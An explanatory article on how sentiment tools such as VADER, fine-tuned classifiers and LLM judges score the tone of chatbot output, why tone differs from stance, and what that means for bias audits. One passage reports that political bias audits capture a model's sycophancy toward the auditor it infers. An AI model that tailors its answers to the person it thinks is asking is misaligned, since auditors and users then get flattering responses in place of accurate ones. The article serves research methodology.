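# Sentiment tools as measures of opinion in AI-generated text

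## What do researchers hope to learn by scoring the tone of generated text?

Sentiment analysis is the automatic grading of text by how positive, neutral or negative its wording is. It developed around product reviews and social media posts, where people write to say what they like and dislike. Researchers now also apply it to text written by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of them measure tone to find out whether a model's output is for or against a social group, a politician, a policy or people in general.

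Sentiment polarity is how positive, neutral or negative the wording of a text is overall. A sentiment tool is a ready-made program that gives a text a polarity score or label, and that researchers use without retraining it on the texts they are studying. The target is the person, group, policy or claim that an opinion is about. In a review of a kettle, the target is obvious, and the reviewer nearly always means the tone as a verdict on the kettle. Most of the difficulties with generated text arise because the target of a chatbot's paragraph about a senator or an ethnic group may be unclear, and the tone may not be a verdict on that target.

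Three kinds of research rely on these scores. Bias tests compare the tone of texts about different social groups. Political audits do the same for texts about different politicians, parties or policies. Newer work scores what AI agents post on their own social networks. These agents are programs that use language models and act with little human direction.

### The usual procedure

In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) describe what they call the standard pipeline for bias tests. Researchers write prompts that differ only in the target, generate many texts from each prompt, score every text with an automatic tool, and compare the scores between targets.

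Suppose a researcher wants to know how a chatbot writes about retired miners. For comparison, she writes two prompts that differ by only one word: "Write a short paragraph about the retired miners in our town" and "Write a short paragraph about the retired teachers in our town". If the second prompt had also asked for a funny paragraph, she could not tell whether a more positive tone came from the change of occupation or the request for humor.

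Real studies use many such pairs. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wrote ten sentence openings for each kind of target, such as "My friend is a/an ___, and we", and filled the gaps with 29 occupations, 10 countries or 34 first names. Other studies take their openings from an existing collection such as BOLD, which draws them from Wikipedia. For a political audit, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) put the names of 290 public figures into neutral requests, such as asking for the most important facts to know about a person.

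The second step is to generate the texts, and one per prompt is rarely enough. A language model normally picks each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same prompt gives a different paragraph each time. Huang and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations of each opening. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models* (2023) used 50 for each of 266 prompts, or 13,300 texts per model. In the miners example, the researcher generates 200 paragraphs about each group.

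She then runs all 400 through a sentiment tool, which gives each a score from -1 to +1 and a label. A paragraph about teachers who still run the town library on Saturdays gets 0.8. A paragraph about miners with damaged lungs, in a town that never recovered after the pit closed, gets -0.6.

In the last step she compares the two sets. Suppose the paragraphs about teachers average 0.62 and those about miners 0.31. She could instead report that 84% of the paragraphs about teachers are positive and 4% negative, against 61% and 22% for the miners. Akyürek and colleagues divide one group's average by the other's, which here gives a ratio of 2. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* that a bias score twice as high need not mean a model is twice as biased, because the score may not increase in proportion to the bias.

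Two sets of texts can have the same average score even if one is uniformly mild and the other mixes very positive texts with very negative ones. Huang and colleagues therefore compare the whole spread of scores, using the Wasserstein-1 distance. Their scores run from 0 to 1. For any cut-off on that scale, each set has some share of texts scoring above it, and the distance is the average gap between the two shares over all possible cut-offs. They had GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continue the sentence about a friend who is a baker or an accountant. The distance between the two sets of scores was 0.13, so the shares above the cut-off differed by 13 percentage points on average.

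Studies of AI agents often skip the first two steps because the texts already exist. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) used a sentiment tool to label nearly 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. The sample is large, but nobody matched the posts to one another, so two that differ in tone may also differ in topic, length, author and purpose.

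### Four claims that one comparison may have to support

The researcher might draw any of four conclusions from the gap of 0.31 between the scores for teachers and miners, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

The most modest conclusion is that the wording about teachers is more positive. To support it, she needs the scores and some assurance that the tool grades paragraphs like hers roughly as a human reader would. Ben Chaabane and colleagues mostly limit themselves to conclusions of this kind. They treat their labels as measurements of sentiment in the text and say explicitly that they do not take them as evidence that agents have emotions.

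A bolder conclusion is that the texts favour the teachers over the miners. That is a claim about stance, the opinion a text expresses for, against or neutral towards a named target. To make it, she has to know what the positive and negative words are about and who is speaking. The bleak paragraph about damaged lungs may be entirely on the miners' side. *Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026), a study of political bias in a Welsh news outlet, gives this example from party politics: "Plaid criticised the devastating policy". The language is negative, but it is directed at the policy, and the party, Plaid Cymru, is the critic. A single score for the sentence cannot show that difference. Rozado tries to solve this problem by asking a language model to label the sentiment towards a particular public figure. That is already a question about stance, although the study calls the result sentiment.

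The researcher might go further and say that the texts lower the miners' standing. This is a claim about regard, which is how well or badly a text leads readers to think of a social group, whatever its overall tone. Friendly wording can lower regard. A sentiment tool would score "The miners are simple, cheerful souls who never trouble anyone with an opinion" as positive, and its author may even be fond of miners. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) report in *Position*, a paper on how to measure what generative AI does, that a first list of demeaning patterns in their own industry work left out calling people with disabilities "inspirational". To support a claim about regard, the researcher needs an account of what counts as demeaning and evidence of how readers, preferably including members of the group, take the texts.

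The strongest claim is that the model has an attitude to miners, meaning a lasting tendency to evaluate them in the same direction across prompts and tasks. Such a tendency need not involve feelings, but establishing it takes much more than 400 paragraphs written to two prompts. The researcher would have to reword her request, vary who seems to be asking, and use tasks other than description, such as ranking applicants for a flat when some of them are former miners. Changing the task matters because, as Lin and Li (2025) explain in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey of covert bias, a model may reject the suggestion that men make better leaders and still prefer male candidates when it has to choose one. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied only the stated identity of the person asking and concluded that a model's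 political bias is a profile of responses to different people, not a single fixed position.

None of these claims implies another. A text can favour its target in gloomy language, or flatter a group while diminishing it. Each successive claim requires the researcher to find out more beyond the score.

In practice, studies move quickly from the tone of a text to broader conclusions. *Exposing Bias in Online Communities* does this with some care, saying that consistently negative sentiment towards a group "can be a good indicator of bias", especially when comparable groups fare better. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) goes much further on less evidence. Its sentiment analysis found 248 negative texts among 3,050 posts and 318 among 5,839 comments, and from these low shares it infers a "highly constructive, task-oriented community" that works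 by collaborative problem solving. The counts fit that description, but they would fit a network full of cheerful advertising equally well.

### Reliability and validity

Researchers in psychology and education have long had to ask whether a score supports the claim based on it, because they measure things they cannot see, such as intelligence. Van der Wal and colleagues apply this tradition to language models. They distinguish the construct, which is what a researcher wants to know about, from its operationalization, which is the observable stand-in the researcher measures. An IQ test, for example, is a stand-in for intelligence. In the invented study, the average score of 200 paragraphs is a stand-in for whatever the researcher believes about the model and miners. Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) observe in *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* that measures of bias are also stand-ins,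 and that their assumptions often go unstated.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) quote two questions that apply to any such stand-in: "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?"

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement repeats across runs, settings and equivalent tools. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model of teaching quality gave 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching does not change that fast, so the score was largely noise. Most sentiment tools give the same text the same score every time, but noise still enters when the model writes 200 new paragraphs, when the researcher changes "write" to "compose" in the prompt, or when she switches to a supposedly equivalent tool. If the gap between teachers and miners disappears under such changes, she has no finding to interpret.

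Validity is the degree to which a score measures what researchers say it measures. A measure can give consistent results and still be invalid. Jacobs and Wallach describe software that American health programmes used to find the patients most in need of extra care, based on how much each patient's care was likely to cost. Costs are easy to count, but people with poor access to doctors cost little however ill they are, so the software passed over many Black patients who were as sick as the white patients it picked. A sentiment tool that lowers the score for every mention of lung disease would make the same kind of consistent error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) distinguishes random error, which averaging over more paragraphs helps reduce, from systematic error, which averaging does not reduce.

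Van der Wal and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score in a particular context, and only loosely to the tool. The researcher's score of 0.31 can therefore be good evidence about wording but poor evidence about attitude. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study of how to evaluate generative AI, treats it as a cumulative argument from several strands of evidence. Three strands matter most for sentiment scores.

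One way to check a sentiment tool is to compare its labels with the judgments of human readers, which researchers use as the standard. Ben chaabane and colleagues settled the labels of 300 Moltbook records by hand and tried four tools on them before choosing one. The meaning of such a comparison depends on what the readers judged. If they marked how positive each text sounds, their labels can support a claim about wording but not one about stance. Wallach and colleagues regard a check against labelled data, taken alone, as a very narrow test of validity.

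Another check is whether different measures of the same thing agree, which the literature calls convergent validity. Huang and colleagues scored their texts with three differently built sentiment tools so that no finding would depend on the quirks of one. (The distinction between convergent validity and reliability is partly a convention. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a study that counted agreement between bias measures as reliability, where they would call it convergent validity.) The value of such agreement depends on how independent the measures are. Two tools that both score mentions of lung disease as negative will agree about the miners and both be wrong, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that a match with a poorly tested measure gives a false sense of security.

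The remaining criterion is discriminant validity, which means that a measure of one thing should not turn out to measure another. Wallach and colleagues suggest comparing scores for demeaning text with scores for merely negative text on the same outputs. Some overlap is natural, but if the two sets of scores are nearly identical, the supposed measure of demeaning text is probably measuring negativity.

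Researchers sometimes hope that comparing scores across conditions will cancel out the sentiment tool's own biases. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) had six commercial models describe 50 social groups to different stated audiences. They argue that the tools' biases affect all conditions alike and so partly drop out of the differences. This argument has some force in their design because they vary the audience while keeping the described group fixed, so a tool that scores a group's name negatively does so in every condition. The argument is much weaker for the miners and teachers. The word "miners" appears in one set of texts and hardly ever in the other, so a tool that had learned a negative association with that word would produce a gap even if the paragraphs were otherwise identical. Huang and colleagues faced the same problem with bakers and accountants, which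 is why one of their three tools only counts positive and negative opinion words. It is the least accurate of the three, but it has no learned associations with any occupation.

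## How does a sentiment tool turn a text into a score?

Some sentiment tools only count words from a list, including one of the three that Huang and colleagues ran on their sentences about bakers and accountants. Other tools learn to label text from examples that people have labelled. The newest method is to ask a large language model, called an LLM judge in this role, to judge the text's sentiment. Long texts affect the three methods differently, and "neutral" means something different in each.

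### Word lists with rules

Hutto and Gilbert (2014) built VADER, one of the most widely used word-list tools, for social media. They collected more than 9,000 words, emoticons, abbreviations and slang terms, and paid ten people to rate each one, out of context, from -4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept an entry if its average rating was not zero and the raters did not disagree too widely. This left just over 7,500 entries, about 4,200 negative and 3,300 positive by the count in *VADER*, sentibank's guide to the list. "Okay" has a rating of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" -2.5.

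A word not on the list counts as zero. In the teaching notebook *Sentiment Analysis*, Kelber ran VADER on a product review that opens with "This thing is garbage" and got a clearly positive score of 0.44. The list includes "favor", which the reviewer used in "do yourself a favor", but not "garbage" or "dumpster". When Kelber added those two words with negative ratings, the score fell to -0.56.

Some entries on the list make sense only on social media. In the part that Kelber prints, "hand" is rated 2.2, evidently because HAND is short for "have a nice day". The program ignores capitals when it looks up a word, so a chatbot's answer that contains "on the one hand" and "on the other hand" gets 4.4 points for those phrases alone.

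Besides its word list, VADER has rules for words that change the force of other words. To find these rules, two experts read 800 strongly positive or negative tweets and noted what made the feeling stronger or weaker. Hutto and Gilbert then rewrote 30 tweets in several versions, adding an exclamation mark to one and "extremely" to another, and had 30 people rate them. An intensifier such as "extremely" changed the average rating by 0.293, so the program uses that number.

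The calculation has six steps in the version that Hutto, Klein and colleagues published as *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, part of a popular Python library called the Natural Language Toolkit:

1. Look up the rating of each word.
2. If one of the three words before it is an intensifier such as "very", move the rating 0.293 further from zero. A weakening word such as "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer. The effect is a little smaller if the modifier is two or three words away.
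3. If one of the three words before it is a negation such as "not", "never" or "without", multiply the rating by -0.74.
4. If the text contains "but", halve every rating before the first "but" and multiply every rating after it by 1.5.
5. Add up the ratings. The sum is s. Exclamation marks push s further from zero, by 0.292 each for up to four of them. (A word in capitals also gets a stronger rating, at step 2, if the rest of the text is not in capitals.)
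6. Convert s to a number between -1 and +1, the compound score, with the formula compound = s / √(s² + 15).

For "The book was good", s is 1.9, so the formula gives 1.9 / √(3.61 + 15) = 0.4404. The sample output in ecosyste.ms' *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, a copy of the tool's documentation, shows the same score.

The multiplier for negation reverses the sign of a word's rating and shrinks it, on the reasonable assumption that "not good" is weaker criticism than "good" is praise. But it also makes "not great" (-2.29) much worse than "not good" (-1.41) and almost as bad as "horrible", even though most English speakers would use "not great" to criticize a meal gently.

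### A sentence scored by hand

Suppose the chatbot in the study of retired miners writes, "The miners are very active in the town, but their approach is not always admired." Only two of these words are on the list: "active", with a score of 1.7, and "admired", with a score of 2.3.

"Very" comes just before "active" and raises its rating to 1.993. "Not" comes two words before "admired", so VADER multiplies that word's rating of 2.3 by -0.74, giving -1.702. Because of the "but", VADER halves the first rating to 0.997 and multiplies the second by 1.5, giving -2.553. The sum is about -1.556, and the compound score is -1.556 / √(2.42 + 15) = -0.37. With the usual cut-offs, VADER labels the sentence negative.

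If the chatbot had written "and" instead of "but", the sum would have been 0.291 (1.993 - 1.702), giving a score of 0.07 and a positive label. If it had kept "but" and swapped the two halves of the sentence, the score would have been 0.48. These versions differ in emphasis, but they all make the same two claims about the miners.

Longer texts give the rules more chances to fail. Hutto and Gilbert report that looking three words back catches nearly 90% of the negations that reverse the polarity of a text, but they studied tweets. In "I would not describe the plan as good", the "not" is five words before "good", so the program misses it and the score is 0.44. The rule for "but" also suits a tweet better than an essay, because a "but" in the second sentence of a page-long answer strengthens every rating after it by half.

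Repeated words cause another error in the Toolkit's version. When a word occurs twice, the program checks the words around its first occurrence both times. In "The roads are good. The schools are not good", it therefore misses the "not" and adds 1.9 points for each "good", which gives a score of 0.70. With the negation applied, the score would have been 0.13.

### What neutral means, and what happens to long texts

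VADER labels a text neutral when its word ratings add up to almost zero. This happens when the text contains no words from VADER's list, as in a bus timetable, or when praise and blame cancel out. A text that takes no side can still be labelled negative. For example, "There are arguments for the ban and arguments against it" scores -0.84 because VADER rates "arguments" at -1.7 and "ban" at -2.6.

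Researchers choose how close to zero a score must be to count as neutral. Hutto and Gilbert call a text positive at 0.05 or above and negative at -0.05 or below. A sum of only about 0.2 in either direction reaches that threshold, so a single mildly rated word is enough. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), a well-known bias test with sentence openings from Wikipedia, used ±0.5, which requires a sum of about 2.2 in either direction. The following table gives the score for several sums and the label under each threshold.

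| Sum of ratings (s) | Example | Compound score | Label with ±0.05 | Label with ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | "authority" alone | 0.08 | positive | neutral |
| 0.9 | "okay" alone | 0.23 | positive | neutral |
| 1.9 | "good" alone | 0.44 | positive | neutral |
| 3.1 | "great" alone | 0.62 | positive | positive |
| 4 | two or three mild compliments | 0.72 | positive | positive |
| 10 | a favourable paragraph | 0.93 | positive | positive |
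| 20 | a favourable page | 0.98 | positive | positive |

Neither cut-off is obviously right. With ±0.05, a sentence about the local authority is wrongly counted as positive, and with ±0.5, "The book was good" is wrongly counted as neutral. Dhamala and colleagues say they chose ±0.5 using "some texts with known sentiment label", and 76.72% of their texts about actors and actresses then came out neutral. With the lower cut-off, that share could only have been the same or smaller. ecosyste.ms gives ±0.05 as the typical value, while vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring*, on the tool's documentation site, gives ±0.5. Two studies can therefore both report "the share of positive texts according to VADER" but use different cut-offs to calculate it.

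The lower rows of the table show a different problem: the scores saturate. VADER adds ratings instead of averaging them, so a long text tends to reach a large sum just because it contains more listed words. The formula then compresses large sums. Raising the sum from 0 to 1 increases the score by 0.25, but raising it from 10 to 20 increases the score by only 0.05.

This matters a great deal for chatbots, which often answer a short question with several hundred words. According to a comment in the program, the constant 15 approximates the largest expected sum. A tweet will seldom reach that sum, but a 300-word answer can reach it with only eight uses of "good". Suppose the chatbot writes long, friendly essays about both miners and teachers, with typical sums of 10 for the miners and 20 for the teachers. The essays about teachers contain twice as much net praise, but the average scores would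 be about 0.93 and 0.98, so the researcher might well report that the two groups fared about the same.

Saturation can also exaggerate a difference. An essay with many positive and many negative words may have a sum near zero, where the scale is most sensitive, so two or three words can move the essay from one label to the other. When most answers in a study score close to +1 or -1, their average mainly reflects how many were positive and how many were negative.

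Hutto and Gilbert tested VADER only on tweets and on single sentences from film reviews, product reviews and newspaper editorials. The documentation advises users to break longer texts into sentences and score each one. Ten sentences that each contain one "good" average 0.44 when scored separately, but score 0.98 as a single text. Averaging prevents a chatbot's answer from scoring higher just because it is longer, but every purely factual sentence pulls the average towards zero.

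TextBlob, another popular word-list tool, takes the mean of the ratings it finds, so a page with ten uses of "good" scores no higher than a sentence with one. The weakness is that a single "wonderful" on an otherwise dry page can set the whole page's score. TextBlob's default method comes from Pattern, a Python package that, according to Hutto and Gilbert, scores text by its adjectives. As with VADER, a score of zero may mean that the text contains no rated words or that the rated words cancel out.

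### Classifiers trained on labelled text

Developers build a classifier from a language model that has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it on texts that people have labelled and adjusting the numbers inside it until its labels mostly match the human ones. The classifier has no word list that a researcher can look through.

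Twitter-RoBERTa is a commonly used sentiment classifier from the CardiffNLP group at Cardiff University. The group took RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, and trained it further on tens of millions of tweets, then on a smaller set that people had marked as positive, neutral or negative. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, uses a different classifier by default in its software library. That classifier was trained on sentences from film reviews and has only two labels, positive and negative.

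Such a classifier computes one raw number for each label and converts these numbers into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number, then divides each result by their total. Suppose the raw numbers for a paragraph about the miners are 1.10 for negative, 2.20 for neutral and 2.08 for positive. The powers are about 3, 9 and 8, which add up to 20, so the probabilities are 0.15, 0.45 and 0.40.

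Most studies then keep only the label with the highest probability. This paragraph counts as neutral, just like one with a neutral probability of 0.99, although its positive probability was almost as high as its neutral one. A researcher who wants a finer measure can subtract the negative probability from the positive one, which here gives 0.25.

These probabilities express how confidently the classifier assigns a label, not how strong the feeling is. "I quite like this kettle, thanks" could reasonably get a positive probability of 0.98, because hardly anyone would call it negative or neutral. A rapturous review with one complaint might get a lower probability. A compound score of 0.98 from VADER and a probability of 0.98 from a classifier are therefore on different scales, even though both often appear in papers as "sentiment scores".

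A fine-tuned classifier labels a text neutral if it resembles the texts that human labellers called neutral in the training data. Depending on their instructions, the labellers may have used that label for plain announcements, tweets with mixed feelings and tweets they could not interpret. A classifier with only two labels has to label every text positive or negative, even one that expresses no sentiment, such as a train timetable.

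In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a RoBERTa classifier to label Moltbook posts as positive, neutral or negative. They kept the most probable label for each post, and most posts came out neutral. To score the sentiment around a particular word, they took the posts containing it, subtracted the number of negative posts from the number of positive ones, and divided by the total of the two. This leaves out the neutral posts. A word that appears in 990 neutral, 8 positive and 2 negative posts gets 0.6, the same as a word that appears in 800 positive and 200 negative posts, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether most of the posts were positive or nearly all were neutral.

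Classifiers of this kind also have a length limit. RoBERTa accepts at most 512 tokens (words and pieces of words), which is usually a little under 400 words of English. A researcher can cut off the end of a longer chatbot answer or score the answer in pieces. Cutting is easier, and some software does it automatically, but then the label describes only the opening. An essay that praises the miners' history for a page and then turns to their conduct in a strike would count as praise.

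Chatbots write differently from Twitter users and film critics. A tweet is short and often expresses one mood, and a sentence in a film review is usually written to pass judgment. A chatbot asked about a new tax may produce five calm paragraphs with advantages, drawbacks and a polite offer to explain more. The classifier was trained on few labelled texts like that. Its probabilities add up to 1 however unfamiliar the text is, so the researcher cannot tell from the output that there is a problem.

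In an example from Kelber's notebook, Hugging Face's default classifier labels a long, mixed review of a racing game negative, with a probability of 0.83. The reviewer praises the game's graphics and physics and complains at some length about one type of event and the menus, but concludes favourably, calling it the best rally game available and not regretting the purchase. The classifier may have labelled the review negative because the complaints take up more space than the praise. Kelber advises using a model trained on the type of text under study. For chatbot prose, that would require a large set of chatbot answers with human labels, and the researcher would no longer be using a ready-made tool.

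### Language models as judges

To use an LLM judge, the researcher writes a prompt that contains the text, a question about its sentiment and usually a list of permitted answers. The language model replies, and a short program extracts the label or number from the reply. The model has already been trained on a lot of general text and trained to follow instructions, so it needs no labelled examples for this task, although the researcher can include a few in the prompt.

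Weitl-Harms and Hastings (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment*, compared LLM judges with VADER and Twitter-RoBERTa. They used 106 sets of feedback in which people had picked five adjectives to describe a product and could explain each choice. The LLMs' scores correlated with experts' scores at up to 0.97, and up to 94% of their labels were correct. The two older tools did not produce statistically significant results. The texts were people's short comments on products, with an obvious target, so these results may not hold for generated text.

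The researcher defines "neutral" in the request. "Answer neutral if the text contains no evaluation" and "answer neutral if the good and bad points balance" will produce different labels for an answer that lists three advantages and three drawbacks of a tax. A request that only says "positive, neutral or negative" leaves the definition to the model. The researcher could also add "mixed" as a fourth label, whereas a fine-tuned classifier would need retraining to use it.

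Three or five categories are the usual choice, according to Weitl-Harms and Hastings. They cite a comparison of two to seven categories in which accuracy fell as the number rose. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because more categories leave more ways to be wrong. Users can instead ask the model for a number, say from -1 to +1, but the model has no formula like VADER's for producing it. A reply of 0.7 is the model's written answer to a question, and nobody can trace it to particular words and ratings.

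The same caution applies when researchers ask the judge to state its confidence and give reasons. In Weitl-Harms and Hastings's study, the models' stated confidence was consistently high, although even the best run mislabelled about 6% of cases. Confidence figures that are nearly always high are of little use for finding errors. The reasons may be more helpful, because a reader can check them against the text. If the judge's stated reason for labelling a paragraph negative is that it mentions lung disease, the researcher has found a problem to fix.

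LLM judges can usually read a whole answer at once, and a researcher can ask them about a named target, as Rozado did with public figures. But their results are harder to reproduce. The same request can produce a different label on a second run, and so can a small change in the question. A company may also alter or withdraw the model, whereas anyone with a copy of VADER's 2014 word list and program can reproduce a score years later. A researcher using an LLM judge should therefore keep at least the exact name of the model version, the full request and all the replies.

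## Does a positive tone mean a favourable opinion?

If a chatbot calls a town's curfew "cruel and useless", the sentence has a negative tone but a favourable stance towards repealing the curfew. The stance depends on which target the researcher chooses. The table below uses repeal as the target and gives an invented sentence of chatbot prose for each combination of tone and stance.

| | Positive tone | Negative tone |
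|---|---|---|
| **For repeal** | "Repeal would be a welcome step and would let young people enjoy the town in the evening." | "The curfew is a cruel and useless law that has punished innocent teenagers for years." |
| **Against repeal** | "The curfew has given families peaceful evenings and a town they can be proud of." | "Repeal would be a reckless mistake, and frightened elderly residents would suffer first." |

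A researcher who counts positive sentences as "for" and negative ones as "against" will misread the sentence about teenagers and the one about peaceful evenings. If she makes the curfew itself the target, all four stance labels reverse but the sentiment scores stay the same, so she will read those two sentences correctly and misread the two that mention repeal.

Praise for one side can also be opposition to another. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, give the example "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup", from which a reader can infer that the writer opposes Donald Trump. A writer may also be happy that something has ended, as in "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", an example from *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text. Or a writer may dislike something and still support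 it, as in "The policy is harsh but necessary", an example from the survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025).

A text can also take a side without expressing any feeling. *Stance Detection* defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition, and an answer can be unemotional. "The council should repeal the curfew in March" has a neutral tone but clearly favours repeal.

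### Tweets with both kinds of label

Measuring how often tone and stance differ requires texts labelled for both. Mohammad and colleagues had 4,163 tweets labelled this way, covering five targets: atheism, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton, the legalization of abortion, and the claim that climate change is a real concern. At least eight people judged each tweet's stance towards its target. A few months later, at least five people judged whether the tweet's language was positive or negative, without seeing the target.

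Even the totals show a mismatch between tone and opinion. In the training portion of the data, 54% of the climate tweets supported the claim and only 4% opposed it, yet half were negative in tone. Of the tweets about atheism, 59% were against it and 60% were positive, presumably because many religious people were writing warmly about God.

Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, found that over 56% of the supportive tweets in the same data used negative language. Only about 9% of all tweets were both supportive and positive, and under a third were both opposed and negative. A sentiment tool could therefore infer the right stance from tone in at most about two fifths of the tweets, although roughly a quarter had no clear stance. In a second set of 6,324 replies about antisemitism, gender, immigration and LGBTQ issues, 54% of the supportive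 tweets were negative.

In the data of Mohammad and colleagues, 34% of tweets expressed an opinion about a person or thing other than the target. Among tweets against the target, the share was 27%. About 28% of the tweets in the Clinton set did not name Clinton, and 67% of those in the abortion set contained neither "abortion" nor the names of the two camps. Both figures are partly a result of the researchers deleting the hashtags they had used to find the tweets, such as #HillNo, so that the writer's stance would not be too obvious. Most readers could still tell which side the writer was on.

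Mohammad and colleagues tested how well tone would predict stance if a sentiment tool made no mistakes. They took human sentiment labels and changed "positive" to "favour" and "negative" to "against", or the reverse for any target where that worked better. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines two shares: how many of the texts given a label should have it, and how many of the texts that should have the label get it. A perfect score is 100. Averaged over "favour" and "against", the converted sentiment labels scored 57.2, while giving every tweet the most common stance for its target scored 65.2. Tone still carried some information, because the converted labels scored higher, 53.1 to 40.1, when all five targets counted equally. But better sentiment tools could not have raised the converted labels' scores, because the sentiment labels already came from people.

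They also trained a simple classifier on the tweets' words and letter sequences, once for tone and once for stance. Adding information from sentiment word lists raised its score for tone from 73.3 to 78.9 but lowered its score for stance from 69.0 to 66.8. When a tweet's opinion was about something other than the target, the score for tone stayed at 79, but the best score for stance fell from 75 to 43. A sentiment tool can therefore measure tone equally well on both kinds of tweet, but its output doesn't show whether the praise or blame is for the target.

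### What happens to a study's conclusions

Political scientists who analyse texts usually want to know who supports what. Bestvater and Monroe (2023), in *Sentiment is Not Stance*, examined how the answer changes when a study measures tone and treats it as support.

Their first case was the Women's March, the protests of January 2017 against the incoming Republican administration. Felmlee and colleagues had run VADER on 2.5 million tweets about the march and taken the positive scores as evidence of wide support. Bestvater and Monroe labelled a fresh sample by hand, with these results:

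| | Positive tone | Negative tone |
|---|---|---|
| **Approves of the march** | 13,242 | 3,723 |
| **Opposes the march** | 494 | 2,153 |

Positive tweets almost always expressed approval of the protest, but so did 63% of negative tweets, because people join protests when they are angry about something. Felmlee and colleagues were right that support was widespread, and VADER's scores understated it.

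The error was more serious when Bestvater and Monroe asked how approval varied with political ideology. They placed about 1,500 authors on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, based on the accounts each author followed. Each one-point step towards the conservative end cut the odds of approving by 85% when approval was measured with human stance labels, but by only 30% when it was measured with VADER. A researcher relying on VADER would have got the direction right but concluded that the march appealed to a much wider political range than it did.

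The second case used 7,146 survey answers that mentioned Donald Trump. The survey had asked what made people proud, hopeful, angry or worried about American politics, so the tone of the answers came from the question, and the respondents' other answers showed whether they approved of Trump. The third case used 3,660 tweets from 2018 about Brett Kavanaugh, a US Supreme Court nominee whom Christine Blasey Ford had accused of sexual assault. Three quarters of these tweets were negative, because his supporters were furious about the delay and his opponents about the nomination.

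The next table compares the three cases. The last two columns give the factor by which the odds of approval change with each step towards the conservative end of the ideology scale, so a value of 1 means ideology makes no difference.

| Texts | Correlation of tone and stance | Tone matches stance | Change in odds according to VADER | Change in odds according to true stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
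| Women's March | 0.44 | 78% | × 0.70 | × 0.15 |
| Trump | 0.51 | 76% | × 1.27 | × 9.0 |
| Kavanaugh | 0.03 | 49% | × 1.01 | × 8.7 |

In the tweets about Kavanaugh, tone matched stance about as often as expected by chance. Judged by tone alone, liberals and conservatives appeared to dislike him equally, which is implausible for a conservative judge at the centre of a bitter partisan fight.

Because VADER is old and simple, Bestvater and Monroe also trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on human sentiment labels for the Kavanaugh tweets. Its F1 score for tone, where 1 is perfect, was 0.954, compared with VADER's 0.754. Its score for stance was 0.582, only slightly better than guessing. When trained on stance labels instead, BERT scored 0.938 for stance, but this requires hand-labelled texts about the target in question. The sentiment-trained model did not improve the ideology result either,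 as its estimate of the effect was even closer to zero than VADER's.

### What a language model does when asked for "sentiment"

An LLM judge could in principle work out what a researcher wants when they ask for sentiment. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B. Each model labelled 2,390 tweets about politicians three times, with a different prompt each time. People had already labelled the same tweets as showing support, opposition or no opinion. One prompt explained stance and asked for it, another explained emotional valence (how positive or negative the feeling in a text is) and asked for that, and the third asked for sentiment without explaining it.

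All three models recovered the human stance labels best with the stance prompt, next best with the sentiment prompt, and worst with the valence prompt. For the two large models, the stance prompt worked much better than the other two. Llama did rather badly with all three prompts.

Burnham also found that each model's sentiment labels mostly agreed with its valence labels, but much less with its stance labels. Burnham concludes that a researcher who asks for sentiment but wants opinion should expect the right label at most about two thirds of the time, before counting the model's other mistakes. That figure does not apply directly to audits such as Rozado's, which named a target in the request. On a further 2,000 tweets, which people had labelled for valence, the valence prompt did slightly better than the sentiment prompt with every model.

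Nobody seems to have repeated this three-way comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study, *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026), tested only stance prompts. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 chose the right label out of three for 78.5% of 3,006 pairs of an English text and a target, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 74.8%. So asking for stance is the right request, but both models still got more than a fifth of the labels wrong. On 2,584 Chinese conversations, GPT-5.6 made about 650 errors, but it confused "favour" with "against" in only 35 of them. Nearly all the rest involved the neutral label, which is a worry for anyone studying chatbots because so much of what chatbots write is meant to be balanced.

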